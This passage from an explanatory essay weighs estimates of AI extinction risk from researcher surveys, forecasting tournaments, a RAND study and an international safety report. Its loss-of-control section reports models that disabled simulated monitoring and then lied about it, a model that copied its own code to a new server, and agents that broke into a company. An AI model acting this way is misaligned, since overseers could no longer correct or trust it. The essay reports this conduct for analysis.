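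Field found that opinions on separate questions tended to form two clusters. People in one cluster see AI as a tool that its users can control. They tend to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that people can always turn off a badly behaved one, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People in the other see advanced AI as an agent that may escape control. They expect it to develop drives for self-preservation and want technical researchers to worry about catastrophe. The split between the clusters resembles the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy.

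Field's most quotable result is that 78% (77% in his table) agreed that technical AI researchers "should be concerned about catastrophic risks". People can agree with that without being very worried. In the same survey, 43% agreed that catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth agreed with both statements, since 77% and 43% add up to 120%. The two views are compatible, just as a structural engineer can think both that engineers should worry about bridges collapsing and that newspapers exaggerate how often it happens.

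Concern about catastrophic AI risks extends beyond the AI safety community, although academics and people in industry lean slightly, on average, towards thinking the risks are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with 3 as neutral, academics averaged 3.95 and people in industry 3.71 on whether researchers should be concerned. On whether the risks are overstated, academics averaged 3.27 and people in industry 3.57, while safety researchers averaged 1.57.

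### Two explanations for unfamiliarity

Field also asked how well people knew certain terms, including "instrumental convergence", Bostrom's idea that different goals lead to the same intermediate ones. He writes in his abstract that only 21% had heard of it, but in his detailed results 21% is the share who knew it well or fairly well. About 16% knew a little, and 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

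Respondents who knew AI safety terms were more worried. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising AI systems that outperform people), 15% agreed that people can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from rejecting its premises. If he is right, many sceptics would change their minds after reading the arguments.

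But the correlation doesn't show which way the cause runs. People who find the idea of rogue AI plausible may go on to read about it and learn its vocabulary, while people who find it silly stop early. Similarly, someone who knows what astrologers mean by a "trine" is more likely to believe in astrology, but few would attribute astronomers' scepticism to not having studied it enough. Knowledge plausibly does change minds in other cases, such as vaccines, where people who understand how they work are probably more willing to have one.

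Several of Field's own results make the ignorance explanation less convincing:

- The link is weak. The correlation between knowing "instrumental convergence" and thinking the risks are overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.
- People can hold an idea without knowing its name. About half the respondents expected drives for self-preservation to emerge in advanced AI, which is far more than knew the term well.
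- The most worried respondents knew slightly less about ordinary machine learning. By the same reasoning, a sceptic could say that they are worried because they don't understand how the systems work.

Safety researchers also account for part of the gap. Suppose that 25 respondents knew the term "scalable oversight" and four of them, or 16%, believed in the off switch. If eight of the 25 were safety researchers and none of them did, the share among the other 17 would be 24%. The gap with the 41% group would shrink from 25 percentage points to 17, and the 24% would represent only four people.

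Field ran a small experiment that could have separated the explanations. He randomly gave each participant one of four short texts, including an account of alignment by Stuart Russell and, for comparison, a news article that didn't mention extinction. If sceptics lacked the arguments, Russell's text should have moved them more than the news article did. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but too little to distinguish from chance. Only 87 people took part, about 22 for each text, and a few minutes' reading can't teach as much as a course. The experiment therefore neither supports nor rules out the ignorance explanation. A better version would teach a few hundred sceptical researchers the full argument and the best objections to it, then ask for their views again a year later.

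Field warns that people interested in AI safety may have been more likely to answer his email. His survey had the same response rate as AI Impacts' but was a small fraction of the size, so his percentages deserve less weight than the patterns he found.

### What else researchers worry about

Cybernews, which covers computer security, surveyed 103 published AI researchers between 1 and 9 October 2026, after the summer's break-ins and Coxon's resignation. The survey did not include security professionals, so it can't show whether they disagree with AI researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian report on the results, 30.4% found it very plausible that an AI able to improve itself would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. Another 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% not at all plausible.

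"Somewhat plausible" could mean 2% or 40%, and a major risk to humanity need not be a risk of extinction. Most of the researchers thought the main danger was how people would use AI, and 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be good. Nearly 40% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), which appears to describe the same survey, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping that development.

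A larger group of experts spread their concern widely. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a Delphi study, in which experts give ratings, see the group's answers and can then revise their own. The 272 experts each picked the three of 24 risks that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. They most often chose weapons and cyberattacks (26.8%), followed by concentration of power (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%). Dangerous AI capabilities, the category nearest to the extinction argument, was chosen by 21.6%. Random picks would have given each risk 12.5%, so none of these stands far above the rest.

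According to NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, 272 experts, apparently the same ones, put the chance that dangerous capabilities will cause a catastrophe by 2030 at 21.5%. They counted mass casualties or losses above $100 billion as a catastrophe, a threshold that Hurricane Katrina's losses exceeded. A reader who saw only "21.5%" and "catastrophic" could easily mistake the figure for a p(doom).

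Ordinary harms also worried more people in 2023. DailyAI reports that 86% of the researchers in that year's survey were concerned about deepfakes, and that about 70% wanted safety research to be a higher priority. But someone worried only about deepfakes could want more safety research too.

### Whether building AI makes someone an expert on extinction

Gary Marcus has objected that people who build AI often know little about the fields from which they expect disaster to come. Surveying more of them doesn't answer that objection. In a passage quoted in Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*, Sandkühler and colleagues, the researchers behind the 2023 survey, themselves write that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth".

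AI researchers have had trouble forecasting progress in their own field. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, their forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 12 years earlier. A group that revises a forecast about its own technology that much in about a year probably doesn't have a stable estimate of how the technology would affect human survival.

People at the leading companies know more about the newest models, and a few give higher numbers. Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and published 12 of the interviews. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half, according to SMARTmania's Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10%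 or more and called that absurdly high. Palisade found its subjects through its own contacts and admits that they are not representative and include too many people from safety teams. The interviews therefore can't make up for AI Impacts having reached too few people at these companies.

Close agreement would not prove expertise either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered AI Impacts' question. Their average answer was 10.2%, and their answers varied only a fifth as much as the researchers' did in 2023. The models probably agree because they learned from much the same human writing, so their answers should not count as 241 independent opinions.

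Researchers' answers are more useful on what training does to a model's goals, the part of the argument they study. Field's respondents were split even on that, with 37% saying future AIs would be tools without goals of their own and 51% expecting drives for self-preservation to emerge. In the Delphi study, experts rated the severity and likelihood of risks only in their own field. An extinction survey could do the same, asking machine learning researchers about training, security engineers about containment and epidemiologists about survival. Readers could then see which step of the argument the experts doubt most.

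## What forecasters, risk analysts and official reports conclude

In surveys, AI researchers estimate the risk but seldom have to defend their estimates. Organizers of forecasting tournaments ask participants, including people who don't work on AI, to give reasons, argue with each other and revise their forecasts. Analysts at the RAND Corporation have tried to work out how an AI could physically kill everyone. A group of scientists also reviews the evidence on AI risk for governments, with advice from a panel that more than 30 countries and international bodies helped choose.

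These forecasters, analysts and report writers mostly work outside the AI safety community, but some have received funding from it. Open Philanthropy, the largest donor to AI safety, paid for one of the main forecasting studies. It has also given RAND millions of dollars, though RAND does much of its work for the American government. The British government supports the scientific review.

### The 2022 tournament

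From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute, whose researchers include the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. It recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the superforecasters had a record of accurate short-term forecasts and the experts worked in various fields relevant to existential risk. The institute rewarded participants for accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments.

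Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts with the institute, gives these medians:

| Outcome by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | 0.38% | 3% |

Spread evenly over the 78 years to 2100, the superforecasters' extinction figure is about 0.005% a year, half the limit that Chauncey Starr recommended for nuclear power. The AI experts' figure, spread the same way, is nearly four times the limit. A safety engineer who accepted these forecasts as evidence would therefore want to examine even the superforecasters' lower figure.

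The organisers had hoped that the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill would lead both groups to similar answers, but Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* reports that months of discussion changed few minds on either side.

The design may have contributed to this. Nobody can collect a prize for correctly predicting extinction, so the rewards were weakest on the most important question. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, and the experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in extreme risks. The reading material on AI listed seven earlier estimates, four of them exactly 5%, which may have pulled some answers towards that number.

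### Eight weeks with the other side

The Forecasting Research Institute then tried a smaller, more intense version, bringing together 11 sceptics and 11 people concerned about AI in April and May 2023. It published the results in 2024 as *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned group consisted of experts suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by other effective altruists.

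Participants read background material, made forecasts and argued online and in video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well by the end, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the disagreement that remained.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
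|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI causes extinction or a collapse of civilisation by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance that over 60% of humans die within some five-year period before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| Chance that by 2100 AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant fields | 90% | 88% |
| Chance that AI has severe negative effects on humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
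| Year in which AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The groups agreed that very capable AI was coming but disagreed about what would happen next. Their forecasts of when AI would replace people as the main influence on events were 405 years apart. The sceptics thought killing everyone would remain difficult. They also expected AI systems to develop dangerous goals less often, and society to respond better to the danger, than the other group did.

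The Forecasting Research Institute also looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's minds) that would be resolved by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. But the institute expected the answer to close only about 1.2 percentage points of a 22.7-point gap. Big cruxes may be rare because people who could settle a large disagreement with one question would probably have done so already.

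The concerned participants would have learned most from progress, or the lack of it, in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about new lethal technologies and real demonstrations of AI seeking power in harmful ways. A breakthrough in alignment could therefore reassure the concerned participants without changing the sceptics' estimate. AI's near-term effect on the economy and its progress at many particular skills are often debated, but they hardly mattered to either group's estimate.

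Much of the gap seems to come from different starting points. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the arrival of humans, which wiped out large mammals on most continents. The concerned group was also more willing to trust an argument with several theoretical steps.

A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement argued that anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, whereas a sceptic can point out that it has never happened. Another commenter agreed but thought the result should still worry the concerned group, because long arguments about the future are usually wrong and this one had failed to persuade people chosen for their accuracy. Both points are reasonable. The concerned group needed a long argument to make its case, but that doesn't make the argument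 more reliable.

Twenty-two people are too few to represent either side, and the funder's staff helped choose one of the groups. The study is more useful for explaining the disagreement than for estimating the risk.

### What the forecasters got wrong

By mid-2025, 38 of the 2022 tournament's short-term questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts had been about equally accurate overall, and much more accurate than educated members of the public, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated progress in AI and overestimated progress in climate technology.

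The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that the superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than the experts did. Language models scored significantly higher than either group expected on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading comprehension.

The superforecasters' underestimates of AI test scores are weak evidence that they also underestimated extinction risk. A forecast of extinction combines the chance that powerful AI will arrive with a judgement about what it will do, and the test scores bear mainly on its arrival. The sceptics in the 2024 study already gave powerful AI a 90% chance of arriving by 2100. If all the risk comes from such AI, raising that to 100% would move their estimate of catastrophe only from 0.12% to 0.13%. Their estimate is low almost entirely because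 they judge that powerful AI won't destroy civilisation, and no benchmark has tested that judgement.

Speed still matters, because people have less time to respond when AI improves quickly. Suppose a forecaster thinks a catastrophe has a 10% chance if progress is rapid and a 2% chance if it is slow. If she gives rapid progress a 20% chance, her overall estimate is 3.6%. If the benchmark results lead her to raise the chance of rapid progress to 60%, her overall estimate nearly doubles to 6.8%, but she still thinks a catastrophe is unlikely.

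The 10% and the 2% are real forecasts from experts on the institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which answers questions about AI several times a year.

### The forecasts of 2026

The panel's forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) are about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (over 800 million people) within five years, not about extinction. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek version of a Bloomberg article, gives the overall medians, and the institute gives the experts' answers for slow and rapid progress.

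| Forecast for an AI catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.1% | 0.88% | 2.4% |
| Experts | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| Experts, if AI progress is slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Experts, if AI progress is rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant by 2030, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Even in the rapid scenario, the median expert gives a 5% chance that AI kills a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger's figure of over 10% is for the death of everyone by around 2036.

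The superforecasters' median has barely changed since 2022, when they put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13%, although the two panels may have had different members. But the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) found that, within nine months, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's effect on the world.

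In 2022, extinction made up about 18% of the catastrophe risk estimated by superforecasters and 25% of that estimated by AI experts. If those shares still hold, the chance of extinction by 2100 would be very roughly 0.4% based on the superforecasters' estimates and 1.3% based on the experts'. Nobody on the panel gave these numbers, and they would be too high if the panel's forecasts included a few new scenarios in which AI kills many people but not everyone.

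Superforecasters considered smaller disasters likely, giving a 70% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, compared with 62% from the experts and 35% from the public. They most often expected cyberattacks and errors in critical infrastructure.

Probability estimates depend heavily on how large an event must be to count. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026) reports that the 272 experts in the Delphi study judged 18 of 24 risks more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030. But losses of $100 billion were enough to count as a catastrophe, so these estimates don't necessarily conflict with the panel's 0.3%.

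The panel answered between 19 May and 10 June, about a month before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The 2023 sceptics had said that real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would, so the next forecasts will be a good test of that claim.

AI systems now make such forecasts too. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project involving Tetlock in which AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, AI forecasters now match or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. Nobody has shown that they do so on unusual questions. About a year earlier, they were significantly worse at conditional questions ("if this happens, how likely is that?"), and forecasting an AI catastrophe involves many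 of those.

### RAND's search for a way to kill everyone

In 2025 scientists at RAND looked for a way in which AI could cause extinction, which a forecaster can leave unspecified when giving a probability. Michael Vermeer, who led the study, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that pandemics and nuclear war had seemed more real to him than AI doom. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity with pathogens* (2025) lists the three routes the team considered as nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering, meaning deliberate damage to the climate.

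They tried to rule out each route. This is a demanding test for a sceptic, because a route that cannot be ruled out may still be extremely unlikely.

- **Nuclear war.** The team ruled this out as a cause of extinction. An AI might well start a nuclear war, but the world has too few usable warheads to kill everyone. Hundreds of millions of people, or perhaps billions, would still die.
- **Pathogens.** The team considered these a bigger threat than nuclear war, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. But an AI would still need some further way to reach the people whom the disease didn't kill.
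- **Geoengineering.** The team thought ordinary climate change unlikely to cause extinction. But it found extinction plausible if an AI secretly produced huge quantities of extremely potent greenhouse gases.

Writers in Breakthrough Journal find the team's judgements about nuclear weapons and greenhouse gases hard to reconcile. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over enough factories to heat the planet couldn't also make more warheads. A possible answer is that warheads need enriched uranium or plutonium, which governments watch closely, while industrial gases come from ordinary chemical plants. Even so, the greenhouse gas route depends on nobody noticing a very large industrial operation, which is the weakest part of the team's case.

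RAND concluded that it is possible but extremely difficult for AI to cause human extinction. The Sociable reports that AI could do great damage if someone programmed it to, gave it enough access to critical systems and let it make decisions.

An AI that somebody programs to kill people is a different danger from the one in Carlsmith's argument, where the AI pursues some other goal and people are in the way. An AI that isn't trying to cause extinction might never hunt down the last survivors. It might also change the environment over many decades for its own purposes, which would give it much more time than a deliberate attack would. RAND's study is therefore good evidence against the idea that a single stolen weapon could cause human extinction, but weaker evidence about a world in which people have already lost control permanently.

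### The international report on loss of control

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the research on that kind of loss. Governments commissioned the report series after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. The UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, provide its secretariat.

Bengio chairs the report and has warned of extinction, so he isn't a neutral judge. But Sayash Kapoor was one of its writers, and its senior advisers include Arvind Narayanan as well as Hinton and Stuart Russell. Reviewers came from organisations including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Contributors don't necessarily agree with every sentence. The report makes no policy recommendations and gives no probability of extinction.

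Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which AI operates outside anyone's control and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. It would take three things:

- AI has the abilities to undermine control, such as deceiving its overseers and carrying out long plans.
- It tends to use those abilities harmfully, because of its training or because someone tells it to.
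- People deploy it somewhere with enough access and permissions to do damage.

Companies have more direct control over the last condition than over the others. An agent that can rent cloud computers has a chance to copy itself, unlike a customer-service chatbot without that access.

The evidence on the other two came mostly from laboratories. When researchers told models to reach a goal "at all costs", the models switched off a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another test, a model copied what it took to be its own code to a new server. But models usually failed in basic ways or got caught, and they couldn't reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. Bengio and colleagues concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of loss of control.

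That was in February 2026, and July's attack has made part of it out of date. Bengio and colleagues had written that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress, but the Hugging Face agents worked together for days and broke into a real company. The researchers' finding about persistence has held up better, since the agents had made no effective preparations for a shutdown.

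Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about extinction, and they don't try to settle the question. Some experts find extinction plausible, while others think AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues attribute the disagreement to different expectations about what future AI will be able to do, how it will behave and where people will use it. They don't say how many experts are on each side.

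They say that researchers have few detailed accounts of how loss of control would unfold, and that the evidence can't reliably show how today's misbehaviour would change in more capable systems. The previous year's *International AI Safety Report* (2025) said that researchers had described the routes from loss of control to catastrophe only "in broad strokes". It also pointed out that losing control need not be catastrophic. Computer viruses, for example, have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without causing the internet to collapse.

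Governments face what Bengio and colleagues call an evidence dilemma. Acting too early may lock in measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. A group that includes both Bengio and Kapoor agreed on this, which undermines the claim that only a closed circle takes loss of control seriously. Their agreement also gives little support to the claim that experts have established a high risk of extinction.

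### Whether the numbers mean anything

The Breakthrough Journal article, whose title calls p(doom) stupid, criticizes people for making precise-looking claims about catastrophe without examining the assumptions and mathematics behind them. It also argues that extinction is the wrong standard, because an AI-enabled nuclear war would be unthinkable even if a billion people survived.

Narayanan and Kapoor make a more detailed case in *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), a reprint of a 2024 essay. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways.

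One way to estimate a risk is to count similar cases. An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. The method becomes less reliable as events become more unusual. No country had left the euro when Greece looked like it might in 2015, but a forecaster could still look at failed negotiations or withdrawals from treaties. For AI extinction, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. The 2024 study partly supports them, because the sceptics and the concerned group chose different comparisons and reached estimates more than a hundred times apart.

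Another way to estimate a risk is to calculate it from a theory, as astronomers can for asteroids because asteroids obey known physics. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* gives an example from 1942, when scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They calculated whether the reaction could release energy faster than the air would lose it, and found that it couldn't. The article recommends the same discipline for AI. AI researchers can adopt that attitude, but they can't do a similar calculation because nobody has equations that predict what a superintelligence would want.

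People arrive at p(doom) through personal judgement. Carlsmith's six premises make his judgement easier to inspect, but most of the inputs are still judgements. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, a newsletter by a political scientist, accepts such percentages as long as everyone understands that they express confidence, not odds like those of a lottery.

Personal judgements of extinction risk can depend heavily on how the question is worded. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another, a 750,000-fold difference. The two questions gave different examples, and one asked for a percentage while the other asked for odds. Experts' answers presumably vary less with wording, but are probably still affected by it.

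The philosopher Carissa Véliz, quoted in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026), says that predictions are "all over the place because we are clueless", though she thinks the superforecasters are probably closer to the truth. The newspaper's headline also gives the wrong timeframe for Hubinger's figure, which he gave for the next decade rather than for 2030.

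Harford suspects that exchanging p(doom) figures may be a way of avoiding serious conversation. He recalls planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast world demand for computing power. Their forecast might have been perfectly accurate, but they hadn't considered that people would want that power in laptops and game consoles. Likewise, a government can't work out from a p(doom) of 10% whether to guard its laboratories, its power grid or the AI companies' test machines.

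The best reply is that every decision contains an implicit forecast, even if nobody writes it down, as *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) points out in Telling the Future, a forecaster's newsletter. Suppose a precaution would halve the chance of extinction but do as much harm as the loss of 80,000 lives. With eight billion people alive, it would be worth taking if the chance of extinction were above 1 in 50,000. A minister who rejects it because the risk is too small is assuming the chance is lower than that, even if she never gives a number. The sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is 60 times that threshold.

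But critics distrust this calculation because almost any harm looks acceptable when weighed against extinction, as Homeland Security Newswire complains. The result also depends on how well the precaution works. If it removed only a thousandth of the risk, the chance of extinction would have to be above 1% to justify it. Nobody has a reliable figure for how much a licence, an audit or a pause would reduce the risk, so arguments about p(doom) are often really about whether a policy would work.

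Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments basing restrictions on forecasts of extinction. They argue that governments have to justify restrictions to the people who bear the burden, and that a stranger's hunch is not enough. They accept that companies may use such forecasts for their own decisions. They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the institute's expert panel, which he considers extremely valuable.

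That objection is strong against a measure that makes sense if the risk is 20% but not if it is 1%, such as a worldwide ban with large costs. It is much weaker against measures that make sense at either estimate, such as isolating test machines and reporting break-ins, because a government can adopt those without deciding which estimate is right.

### Why the same evidence leaves people apart

New evidence doesn't necessarily bring the two sides together, even when they agree about what it means. Suppose one person puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 20%, and both learn of an incident that they consider twice as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. Their estimates should rise to about 2% and 33%, which widens the gap between them from 19 percentage points to about 31.

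Each of them updates by doubling the odds. A 1% chance means odds of 1 to 99, which become 2 to 99, or about 2%. A 20% chance means odds of 1 to 4, which become 2 to 4, or about 33%. The gap between them grows from 19 percentage points to about 31, even though they agree completely about the evidence and reason correctly from it.

| Independent incidents of this kind | Person who started at 1% | Person who started at 20% |
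|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 20% |
| 1 | 2% | 33% |
| 2 | 4% | 50% |
| 4 | 14% | 80% |
| 7 | 56% | 97% |

The second person reaches even odds after two such incidents. The first needs seven to pass even odds, and someone who started at the sceptics' 0.12% would need ten. This calculation assumes the incidents are independent. Anthropic's and Meta's break-ins involved the same contractor and similar errors, so the second break-in should have changed people's estimates much less than the first.

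The two people in the example differ only in what they believed before the alarming event. The one who started at 1% may look unmoved and the one who started at 20% may look hysterical, but neither is being stubborn. In the 2024 study, those earlier beliefs depended largely on whether people saw the world as one that usually changes slowly or one in which cleverer species displace others.

Accuracy on other questions might show whose starting point to trust. Most of the 2024 study's short-term questions will have answers in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute asks, but does not answer, how far the side that was right about 2030 should then be trusted about 2100.
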